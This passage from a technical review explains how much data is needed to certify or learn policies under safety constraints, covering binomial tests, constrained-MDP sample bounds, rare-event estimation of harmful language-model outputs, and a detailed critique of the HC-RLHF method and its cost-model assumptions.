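Some researchers accept the extra error from reusing test data. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) describes new data for each test as ideal, but reuses old data because discarding it would be too wasteful. In its experiments with changing environments, the resulting error could be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming that the environment stays the same. Reusing data is reasonable in a simulation where researchers can measure both errors, but a developer who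 cannot measure them no longer knows the true value of δ.

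## How many samples the methods need

Checking a finished policy can take far fewer samples than learning a good one. Confirming that a policy exceeds its cost threshold in at most 1% of cases can take as few as 299 test cases, however complicated the policy is. Learning a nearly optimal policy can take on the order of 100 million samples, even in a small problem with 1,000 combinations of state and action.

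### Checking a finished policy

Suppose the developer releases a policy only if n independent test cases contain no violations. A policy whose true violation rate is above α passes with probability below (1 − α)ⁿ. The failure probability is therefore at most δ if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Limit α | Cases needed, δ = 5% | Cases needed, δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
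| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level takes much less additional data than lowering the violation rate. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% takes only 2.3 times as much data, while lowering α by a factor of ten takes ten times as much. For an agent, each case is a whole trajectory, so the time needed for a test also depends on how long the task takes.

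The zero-violation test rejects many policies that satisfy the limit. With 299 cases, a policy passes 74% of the time if its true violation rate is 0.1%, 22% of the time if the rate is 0.5%, and 7% of the time if the rate is 0.9%. The developer can pass more of these policies by collecting more cases and allowing a few violations, such as one in 473 cases or two in 628. The developer has to fix the number of cases and the number of allowed violations in advance, because adding cases until the policy passes raises the probability of accepting a policy that exceeds the limit above δ.

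For policies close to the limit, the amount of data depends mostly on the safety margin ρ, the distance between the true violation rate p and the limit. By the normal approximation with δ = 5%, the developer needs about 2.7 · p(1 − p)/ρ² cases. For a 1% limit, that gives:

| True violation rate | Safety margin ρ (percentage points) | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.2 | 5,400 |
| 0.9% | 0.1 | 24,000 |
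| 0.95% | 0.05 | 102,000 |
| 0.99% | 0.01 | 2.7 million |

Even with this much data, the policy passes only about half the time, because its observed rate is about as likely to be above p as below it. The developer would need between 55,000 and 60,000 cases for the policy with a violation rate of 0.9% to pass 80% of the time. Training the policy to a lower violation rate may take less effort than proving that 0.9% is below 1%.

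Hoeffding's inequality, which also works for limits on average cost, needs far more data. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the sample average is ρ below the limit, it requires ln(1/δ)/(2ρ²) cases. For a gap of 0.001 that is 1.5 million, about 62 times the 24,000 in the table. Most of the difference arises because the inequality allows for worst-case costs, whose variance is 28 times that of a violation that happens in 0.9% of cases. When a test finds no violations, the inequality needs about 15,000 cases instead of 299 for a 1% limit, and 1.5 trillion instead of 3 million for a limit of one in a million.

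A limit on how often violations occur is easier to check than a limit on the average cost, because the number of violations in n independent cases has a binomial distribution however the costs are distributed. The developer can therefore use an exact test. The distribution of the average cost depends on how the individual costs are distributed, so the developer has to accept either a wide margin or an extra assumption.

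One of Lu and Yi's algorithms validates policies using Hoeffding's inequality, with 2 · ln(2m/δ)/ρ² fresh trajectories for each of m constraints. It accepts a policy if each observed violation rate is at least ρ/2 below its limit. With one constraint, δ = 5% and ρ = 1%, this takes about 74,000 trajectories. With 95% probability, the test then rejects any policy that breaks the limit and accepts any policy whose true violation rate is at least ρ below it.

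The factor m in that formula comes from Boole's inequality, or the union bound. If the developer tests each of m constraints at δ/m, all m confidence bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer can use the same cases to test every constraint, because the union bound does not require the tests to be independent. For a 1% limit and no violations, ten constraints raise the requirement from 299 cases to 528, and a hundred raise it to 757.

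Even this correction is unnecessary for deciding whether to accept a single candidate, because an unsafe candidate violates at least one particular constraint and passes that constraint's test with probability at most δ. The developer needs the union bound only to report all the bounds together. The bigger difficulty with many constraints is passing every test. A policy with a 0.1% violation rate in each of ten unrelated categories of harm has a 59% chance of a clean record over 528 cases in any one category, but only about a 0.5% chance of a clean record in all ten.

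### Learning under a limit on average cost

Most theory about learning covers tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions and no similarities between them that a learner could exploit. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it can call a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it chooses. Each call counts as one sample. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor γ their discounted totals are at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

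*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) bounds the number of samples a learner needs to come within ε of the best total reward while limiting average cost. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the bounds leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The examples assume 1,000 state–action pairs, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

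| Requirement on average cost | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| May exceed the limit by ε | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10⁸ |
| Must not exceed the limit | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | 10¹⁰ if ζ = 1, 10¹² if ζ = 0.1 |

The first bound matches the known minimum number of samples for problems with no constraint, so adding a constraint requires almost no extra samples if small violations are acceptable. For the strict version, Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

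The new quantity, ζ, is the Slater margin, which is the limit minus the average cost of the safest possible policy. The warehouse robot has a limit of 0.01 falls per run and never falls on the long route, so ζ = 0.01. If even the safest policy barely satisfies the limit, ζ is close to zero.

Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state–action pair and uses them to estimate the transition probabilities. It then runs dual ascent on the estimated model and returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. The estimated costs are slightly wrong, so a policy that exactly meets the limit in the estimated model may exceed it in reality. The strict version therefore tightens the limit by an amount Δ larger than the estimation error.

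Tightening the limit lowers the reward. One way to reduce the average cost by Δ is to use the safest policy a fraction Δ/ζ of the time and the best policy otherwise. The safest policy might get no reward, so this can reduce the total reward by up to (Δ/ζ) · 1/(1 − γ). Keeping that loss below ε requires a Δ of about ε(1 − γ)ζ, so the learner has to estimate the average cost to within this amount instead of ε. The number of samples grows as the inverse square of the error, so replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the first bound gives the second.

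The same ratio between the two bounds appears in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) covers learning without a simulator, where the learner can sample a state only by reaching it. For tasks of H steps, the learner needs SAH³/ε² complete runs if small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) covers agents that run forever and have a limit on their average cost per step. Its bound is SA(B + H)/ε² with small violations and 1/ζ² times as large without them. In this bound, H measures how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost, and B is the longest expected time before the agent settles into states that it keeps revisiting.

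In all three settings, the strict requirement multiplies the amount of data needed by 1/f², where f is the Slater margin as a fraction of the largest possible cost. A margin of 10% requires 100 times as much data, and a margin of 1% requires 10,000 times as much.

A developer can often avoid needing these extra samples. Running the relaxed version with a limit of τ − ε gives a policy whose average cost is at most τ, with no more data than before, provided that some policy can meet the lower limit. The policy's reward is then within ε of the best achievable under the lower limit, rather than under τ. The extra samples are needed to obey τ while also coming close to the best reward achievable under τ.

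Having several constraints can greatly increase the number of samples needed. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm to d constraints. Its sample bound is d times as large as the bound for one constraint in the relaxed version and d³ times as large in the strict version, so the strict bound for ten constraints is 1,000 times the bound for one. Part of the increase arises because the proof has to cover every combination of d multipliers on a grid. These bounds are upper limits on what the algorithm needs, and a better algorithm or proof might reduce them.

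### Learning under a chance constraint

Chance constraints are harder to analyse because the set of safe policies may not be convex and the usual Bellman recursion does not apply. In September 2026, Lu and Yi proved that these difficulties need not increase the amount of data required.

Lu and Yi's method builds on their table of violation probabilities, where the entry q(s, b, h) is the chance of exceeding the budget from state s at step h with b of the budget left. The total discounted cost has infinitely many terms, so they end the table at a step after which further costs are negligible and subtract a small allowance for those costs from the starting budget.

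With known transition probabilities, the learner can fill in this table exactly by working backwards from the last step. With unknown ones, it draws n next states for every state–action pair and forms a set 𝒞(s, a) of all transition distributions that are reasonably consistent with those samples. It then fills in the table with a robust recursion:

q̄(s, b, h) = max over p in 𝒞(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · q̄(s′, b′, h + 1)

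where a is the policy's action, s′ is a possible next state, and b′ is the budget left after paying for a. At the last step, the entry is 1 if the agent has overrun its budget and 0 otherwise.

The recursion uses the worst plausible transition probabilities at every step. Suppose there are 1,000 state–action pairs, each with two possible next states, and δ = 5%. If an action led to a crash in 2 of 100 samples, Lu and Yi's formula for the set of plausible probabilities allows a crash probability of up to about 19%, and the recursion uses 19% if a crash is the worse outcome. If the action led to a crash in 200 of 10,000 samples, the upper limit is about 3%.

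With probability at least 1 − δ, every set contains the true distribution. In that case, the first entry of the table is an upper bound on the policy's true violation probability, which Lu and Yi call a Bellman distributional certificate. A planner chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose certificate is at most α − 3ρ/4. If no policy qualifies, the algorithm returns no policy, much like an algorithm that returns No Solution Found.

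Unlike a Seldonian safety test, the certificate does not need held-out data. Lu and Yi's sets describe the environment rather than a policy, so if the sets are correct, the certificates are valid for all policies at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. Testing each policy separately would require a correction for the number of possible policies, which grows exponentially with the number of states.

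Up to logarithms, and for a fixed number of possible next states, the algorithm needs

|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

samples. The returned policy satisfies the chance constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, and its reward is within ε of the best policy that satisfies it with a margin of ρ, apart from any error in the planner.

Both terms follow from how estimation errors build up over a trajectory. Lu and Yi measure the error in one step with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Over the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter, the divergence adds up to about 1/((1 − γ)n). Pinsker's inequality limits the error in the probability of any event to about the square root of this sum. Setting that error equal to ρ gives n ≈ 1/((1 − γ)ρ²). Total reward can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so its error can be larger by the same factor. Setting this larger error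 equal to ε gives n ≈ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

With 1,000 state–action pairs, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, both terms equal 10⁸. They are equal because ε is 1% of the largest possible reward and ρ is 1% of the range of a probability. A relaxed limit on average cost with the same relative accuracy also takes 10⁸ samples, so limiting how often harm occurs need not take more data than limiting average harm. This comparison is approximate because margins in cost and in probability measure different things, and Lu and Yi caution against comparing their safety term directly with the one for strict limits on average cost.

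The margin ρ must be smaller than α, or no policy that ever violates the threshold can be used as the comparison policy. With α = 0.1% and ρ = 0.05%, the safety term rises to 4 × 10¹⁰, 400 times the reward term.

Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors. But in the problems they construct for the safety term, even the safest policy exceeds the threshold in 22% to 24% of runs. When violations are rare, checking a finished policy takes much less data for a given margin. Learning may too, so the lower bound does not establish how much data a limit of 0.1% requires.

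The best earlier bound, by Yi, Lu and Wu (2025), was S²A(1 − γ)⁻⁴(ε⁻² + ρ⁻²). In the same example, with 100 states and 10 actions, this is about 10¹³, compared with 2 × 10⁸ for the new bound.

The improvement depends on two assumptions. The first is that each action in each state can lead to at most a fixed number of next states. This holds for a robot that can slip only into a neighbouring square, but not for a system whose noise can take it to any state. The bound grows in proportion to this maximum number of next states, so if every state could follow every other, the dependence on S² would return.

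The second assumption is a planning oracle, a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those with acceptable certificates. The theorem covers the number of samples but not the solver's running time. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even when the environment is known and has no randomness. For example, suppose an agent passes a row of items and takes or skips each one, with the item's value as reward and its weight as cost. This is the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution. By contrast, the developer can find the best policy with linear programming when the environment is known and the limit is on average cost.

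In the power-grid experiment, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples per state–action pair, and it chose the best deterministic policy in all 60 with 5,000. The comparison method, which capped average cost at ατ and used the same sets of plausible transitions, never returned a policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Its cap was only 0.045, so even small uncertainties about the grid probably ruled out every policy.

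### Why these bounds give no number for a language model

A table of states for a language model would need a separate entry for every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so the tabular bounds require more data than any developer could collect. Language models learn from far less because they generalise from one prompt to similar ones, which the tabular theory does not allow for.

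The theory's bounds also leave out the samples needed to learn which responses are harmful, which is the hard part for a language model. They assume that the learner knows the rewards and costs and has to discover only the transition probabilities. When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are trivial, because each new token is added to the text.

The formulas for checking a finished policy apply to language models as well as robots because they depend only on α, δ and the margin. For a language model, 299 independent prompts with no violations support a 1% limit, provided the prompts are representative and the harm labels are correct.

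### Estimating very rare behaviours

A model that answers a billion requests a day with a violation rate of one in a million produces 1,000 violations a day. Checking directly that the rate is no higher than this requires about 3 million responses with no violations, all judged correctly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate small probabilities from fewer samples.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it chose its most likely token at each step. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

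The method applies importance sampling to data from a deliberately unsafe model. It adds a vector to the original model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from this altered model, and weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, then 500 samples contain about 250 harmful responses and give an estimate of one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful responses.

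The weights are products over many tokens, so they can vary as much as the weights for long trajectories. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, after which every ratio is 1. They estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and generally matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples.

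The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It can also underestimate the original model's risk by missing a kind of harm that the original occasionally produces but the altered model almost never does. Some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm with the 10,000 ordinary samples that Angell and colleagues used for comparison.

They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can matter more than sampling error. They had another model rewrite each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more effective. Rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in 8 million to 28%. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore can't be relied on for other wordings of the same request.

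Jones, Tong and colleagues address this variation between prompts by extrapolating from the riskiest ones in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model shows the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

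On this scale, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts is 10^−2.67, or about one in 460. For the riskiest of 100,000 it is about one in 60, so a behaviour that looked negligible in testing would be much more likely for some user's prompt.

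Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests to Claude models from 2024 for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same information.

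The forecasts assume that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line and that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The second assumption can easily fail for a public chatbot, because users adapt their requests when the model refuses, and Angell and colleagues showed how much rewording can change the risk. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude and gave no uncertainty estimates for the forecasts. Developers can use such a forecast as a warning, but not as a substitute for an upper bound with a known failure probability δ.

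Another approach, multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine stages, each with a 10% chance of following from the one before. The algorithm starts with many samples, keeps those that come closest to the event, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. It then estimates the event's probability by multiplying the fractions of samples kept at each stage.

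Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to text. They sample only from the original model, and periodically shift effort towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Identifying those responses is difficult. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide would be the probability that a partial response ends in the event, but for an empty response this is the number the developer wants to estimate. A guide is also hard to learn from examples, because an event with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary samples. The paper's method uses a rougher guide for the search and defines the event separately.

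Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, but only the probability that a small transformer with one, two or four layers picks a particular token. They search over the model's internal activations because methods that search over text often find no input that triggers the event and return an estimate of zero. Their estimates depend on a fitted statistical model of normal activations and are biased where that model is wrong. Their method was usually more accurate than the best existing one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they should in a decision to release a model, the existing method often did better because it tends to overestimate.

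## High-confidence constraints in RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues introduced High-Confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF) in 2025. The method trains a language model under a limit on average cost, then runs a safety test against that limit on prompts not used in training. A few thousand held-out responses can be enough for such a test. HC-RLHF releases the model only if it passes. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the developer can keep the model from before this stage.

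### Training with a margin

As in Safe RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmfulness comparisons. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward, with the usual KL term, subject to

C̄ + K(δ) · s ≤ τ

where C̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the costs of recent responses. Safe RLHF requires only C̄ ≤ τ. The factor K(δ) is

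K(δ) = 4 · t_B / √B + 2 · t_n / √n

where B is the batch size in training and n is the number of responses in the safety test. The values t_B and t_n come from Student's t distribution, and both are about 1.3 when δ = 10%.

The second term accounts for the safety test, which will add a margin of t_n · s / √n to the candidate's average cost. Training leaves room for twice that margin, as Thomas and colleagues did. The first term allows for errors in estimating the average cost from a single batch, and for the tendency of a long search to select policies that look safe by chance. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because these values balanced safety and helpfulness well in their experiments.

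Almost all of the pessimism comes from the first term, so a larger test set would barely reduce it. Chittepu and colleagues used δ = 10%, 4,000 test prompts, and four GPUs that each handled 32 responses per step. If B counts all 128 responses, the first term is 0.46 and the second is 0.04, so K(δ) is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 5, training would then aim for an average cost 2.5 points below τ, although passing the test requires a margin of only 0.1.

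This pessimism makes a candidate more likely to pass, but the guarantee would be valid without it. It also does little to limit how often harm occurs. By Cantelli's inequality, a policy whose true average and standard deviation satisfy the constraint with K = 0.5 could still exceed τ in up to 80% of its responses. Guaranteeing a violation rate of at most 1% with this bound would take a K of about 10.

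### The penalty inside the method

HC-RLHF solves the constrained problem by dual ascent. After completing the square and dropping a constant that does not affect training, the penalty on each response is

λ · [C + K(δ) · (C − μ)² / (2s)]

where μ is the running average cost. The squared term comes from the standard deviation in the constraint. With K = 0.5, an extra point of cost counts double for a response two standard deviations above the average. For a response two standard deviations below the average, it counts for nothing. Beyond that point the penalty rises again as the cost falls, because unusually safe responses also increase the standard deviation.

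Chittepu and colleagues use REINFORCE leave-one-out to update the policy. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and training makes the one with the higher penalised reward more likely and the other less likely, in proportion to the difference. This comparison removes the need for a critic, the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

Before the safety test, HC-RLHF is a penalty method with an adaptive weight and a stricter limit than Safe RLHF's. The test provides the guarantee, and would do so however the model was trained.

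### The guarantee and its assumptions

Chittepu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, HC-RLHF returns either a model whose average cost is at most τ or "No Solution Found". The proof follows the general argument for Seldonian algorithms and assumes that the average test score is normally distributed. This is a reasonable approximation with 4,000 responses, unless rare responses have extreme costs.

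They also give a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality instead. For scores between −20 and 20, its margin with 4,000 responses is about 0.7, nearly seven times the t bound's margin in the example above but still much less than the 2.5 points that training leaves. A candidate that reached its training target would therefore pass either test, so dropping the normality assumption might make little difference here.

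The published pseudocode mistakenly compares the upper bound on the raw cost scores with zero instead of τ, and the proof treats the average score as if it were E[C] − τ. Both are correct only when τ = 0. If the limit τ is −9, the algorithm as printed would release a model with an average cost of −1. Subtracting τ from every score fixes both errors.

The data D in this guarantee are prompts. The developer has already trained the cost model, so δ does not cover annotators' mistakes or the cost model's errors. If the cost model gives low scores to some kind of harm, a language model that often causes that harm can pass the test, and adding more test prompts will not fix this.

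### Win rates against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained the small models Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They had GPT-4o-mini compare the responses of HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF models on two sets of prompts. The first came from Safe RLHF's public code and, judging by the reported percentages, contained 83 prompts. The second was a random sample of 100 unseen test prompts. On the first set, GPT-4o-mini gave an overall score that prioritised harmlessness.

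| Model | Question | Prompts | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Overall | 83 | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 100 | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 100 | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 83 | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 100 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 100 | 49% | 18% | 33% |

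They omit the corresponding figures for Qwen2-1.5B but describe the trend as similar.

HC-RLHF did better in every row, but the evidence is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. In a sign test that ignores ties, chance alone would produce a helpfulness difference this large less than 1% of the time for each model. For harmlessness, it would do so about 6% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and about 10% for Qwen2.5-3B.

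This result is strange because the method differs from Safe RLHF mainly in having a stricter safety constraint, which would normally reduce helpfulness. The training algorithm may explain it. Chittepu and colleagues built on Safe RLHF's code, which uses PPO, and describe REINFORCE leave-one-out only for their own method. If they still trained the baseline with PPO, some of the improvement may have come from the new algorithm.

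The judge's ratings may also not have cleanly separated helpfulness from harmlessness. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a later paper from the same group, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models. A judge that rates a response as more helpful because it is clear may therefore also rate it as more harmless.

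Chittepu and colleagues also compared the policies using the reward and cost models from training. When both responses scored as safe, HC-RLHF's response scored higher on the reward model 70% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. This is weaker evidence, because training had optimised the policies for those same scores.

None of these comparisons tests the high-confidence guarantee. The safety test either releases a model or withholds it, and does not change its responses.

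### The 30-trial failure study

To measure how often HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model, Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 10% and a limit of τ = 0. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from their data. They then estimated each model's true average cost on a large held-out dataset. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all 30 were safe.

The 30 trials were bootstrap resamples from a common pool, so they varied less than 30 freshly collected datasets would. If they had been independent, zero failures in 30 would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% allowed, but the true uncertainty is larger.

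Every candidate was safe, so the procedure would have had no failures even without the safety test. The study shows that the training stage reliably met this limit, but it does not show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

The limit may also have been easy to meet. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, trained a cost model on comparisons from BeaverTails, the dataset that HC-RLHF also used. Their Qwen2.5-3B model had an average cost of about zero before any reinforcement learning. If the same was true of HC-RLHF's starting model, Qwen2-1.5B, that model already nearly met the limit.

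### The threshold study

In a second experiment with stricter limits, Chittepu and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 samples, kept 4,000 for the safety test, and tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, but Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial at each limit, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the two training constraints. Safe RLHF's multiplier pushes the average cost towards τ, so a run can easily end slightly above it, whereas HC-RLHF targets an average cost below τ. A developer could give Safe RLHF a similar margin by training it with a limit of −11.5 when the real limit is −9. Chittepu and colleagues do not test this, and they do not report how far Safe RLHF exceeded the limits or how much reward HC-RLHF gave up at each one.

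The safety test would probably have rejected both of the Safe RLHF models that were unsafe, since δ was 10%. Those two models could also have been used to check the test. Running it many times on each model, with a fresh sample of 4,000 prompts each time, would show how often an unsafe model passes, without any further training.

### Average cost and the share of harmful responses

The test certifies only the average score from the cost model, not the share of harmful responses. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues counted a response as harmful if its cost was above zero. In their experiments, one model had an average cost of about zero, so it would have nearly met a limit of zero on average cost, but 45% of its responses were harmful by this measure. When they trained a model with Safe RLHF and a much stricter limit of −10, about 7% of its responses still scored above zero.

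*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this weakness of average limits "safety compensation". Its method penalises violations on each prompt separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt cannot offset a harmful answer to another. The cost model's zero point then matters even more, because the limit has to mean the same thing for every prompt.

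### Does a cost of zero mean anything?

HC-RLHF drops the label terms that fix the zero point of Safe RLHF's cost model and keeps only the comparison term:

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂))

Adding any number b(x) to the costs of all responses to a prompt x leaves this loss unchanged, because b(x) cancels in the difference. The zero level is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains for reward models. But the average cost shifts by the average of b(x), so the same policy can pass or fail at τ = 0 depending on b(x), which the comparisons do not determine. If b(x) varies between prompts, it also adds to the standard deviation, which makes both the training constraint and the test needlessly strict.

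Suppose one prompt has two safe responses, one slightly riskier than the other, and another prompt has two harmful responses, one slightly worse than the other. If annotators are equally consistent about both pairs, a cost model can fit the comparisons perfectly by giving the worse response in each pair a cost of +1 and the better one a cost of −1. A policy that always chooses the better response then has an average cost of −1, even though every answer it gives to the second prompt is harmful.

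Real cost models are probably less arbitrary than this. The same network scores responses to all prompts, and many training pairs contain one safe and one harmful response, so the network can learn features of harmful text that apply across prompts. Even so, a cost of zero may not mark the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

Statisticians often fix the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores add up to zero, so an average item scores zero. The cost model of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues seems to have ended up close to this without such a rule, since the starting model's average cost was about zero. On that scale, a limit of zero means "no more harmful on average than the starting model", which is a low standard if the starting model is often harmful. This also weakens HC-RLHF's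 result that 97% to 99% of its responses were safe, because "safe" meant a cost below zero.

Differences between scores for the same prompt keep their meaning, so a developer can avoid the problem by testing whether the candidate has a lower average cost than the starting model. For each test prompt, the developer would generate one response from each model, then apply the t bound to the differences in cost, where any prompt-dependent offset b(x) cancels. The result would be a statement such as "with 90% confidence, the average cost is at least five points lower than before", which does not depend on where the cost scale has its zero. It would not establish that the candidate is safe in absolute terms.

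### Adding safety labels back

The other solution is to use safety labels, as Safe RLHF does. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that this is not enough, because the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero. Five safe responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. The most harmful of the five is the worse response in four comparisons, which all raise its cost, while its one label lowers it.

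This argument counts each label once, but in Dai and colleagues' loss every comparison includes its own label terms, so the label of that response also counts four times. When the response's cost is zero, each label term pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5, and each comparison pushes it up with a strength below 0.5 if the other responses have lower costs. The label terms therefore outweigh the comparisons, at least when training can set each response's cost separately. A neural network cannot do that exactly, and its zero point may also shift on unfamiliar prompts.

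There is some evidence of such a shift. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* used 1,000 prompts from its own test set, which includes jailbreaks and safe answers containing alarming words. Human experts judged at least 714 of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 as safe. That is far worse than the 85% accuracy or better that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data, so the choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap. Errors like these would make a safety test reject safe models, and the opposite error, classifying unsafe responses as safe, would let unsafe models pass.

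*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces comparisons with a classifier trained only on safety labels. Such a classifier has a natural threshold but may be less useful for training. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined cost model. The guarantee depends only on the score used in the safety test, so a developer could train with a comparison-based cost model and use human labels or a separate classifier to decide whether to release the model.

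### Follow-up research

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues use Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) to address the problem with averages. RAD ranks the new model's costs from lowest to highest, does the same for the starting model, and compares the two lists rank by rank. The average improvement must be at least 10 points, counting any rank where the new model is worse as zero. This constraint is looser than the ideal, first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the new model to be no more likely than the starting model to exceed any given cost.

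A model could therefore meet this constraint by improving half of the ranks by 20 points while its worst 1% of responses became more harmful. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report that such reversals usually shrink towards zero as training proceeds. RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs. Under the cost model, 97% of responses from the version that counts only the worst 10% were safe, averaged over three training runs, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for unweighted RAD. However, the weighted version's responses won fewer comparisons on reward-model score than Safe RLHF's did.

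Because RAD measures improvement over the starting model, shifting the cost model's zero point equally for all prompts has no effect. But RAD pools costs from all prompts before ranking them, so shifts that differ between prompts can change the result. RAD also has no held-out safety test and no specified δ, although a developer could add both.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) applies a safety test to a policy's performance instead of its harmfulness. Its algorithm guarantees performance with high confidence without direct access to the true reward function. A similar guarantee for harm would be valuable because HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only the scores of a learned cost model.

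*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses safety during training, noting that earlier research on Safe RLHF does not explicitly guarantee that each intermediate policy is safe. HC-RLHF also lacks this guarantee because it tests only the final candidate.

There appears to be no independent replication of HC-RLHF and no published test on a model with more than 3 billion parameters. Chittepu and Niekum, two of its developers, co-wrote two 2026 papers that discuss it, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. The experiments in both papers use Safe RLHF as a baseline but omit HC-RLHF.

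## Limiting the share of harmful responses in language-model training

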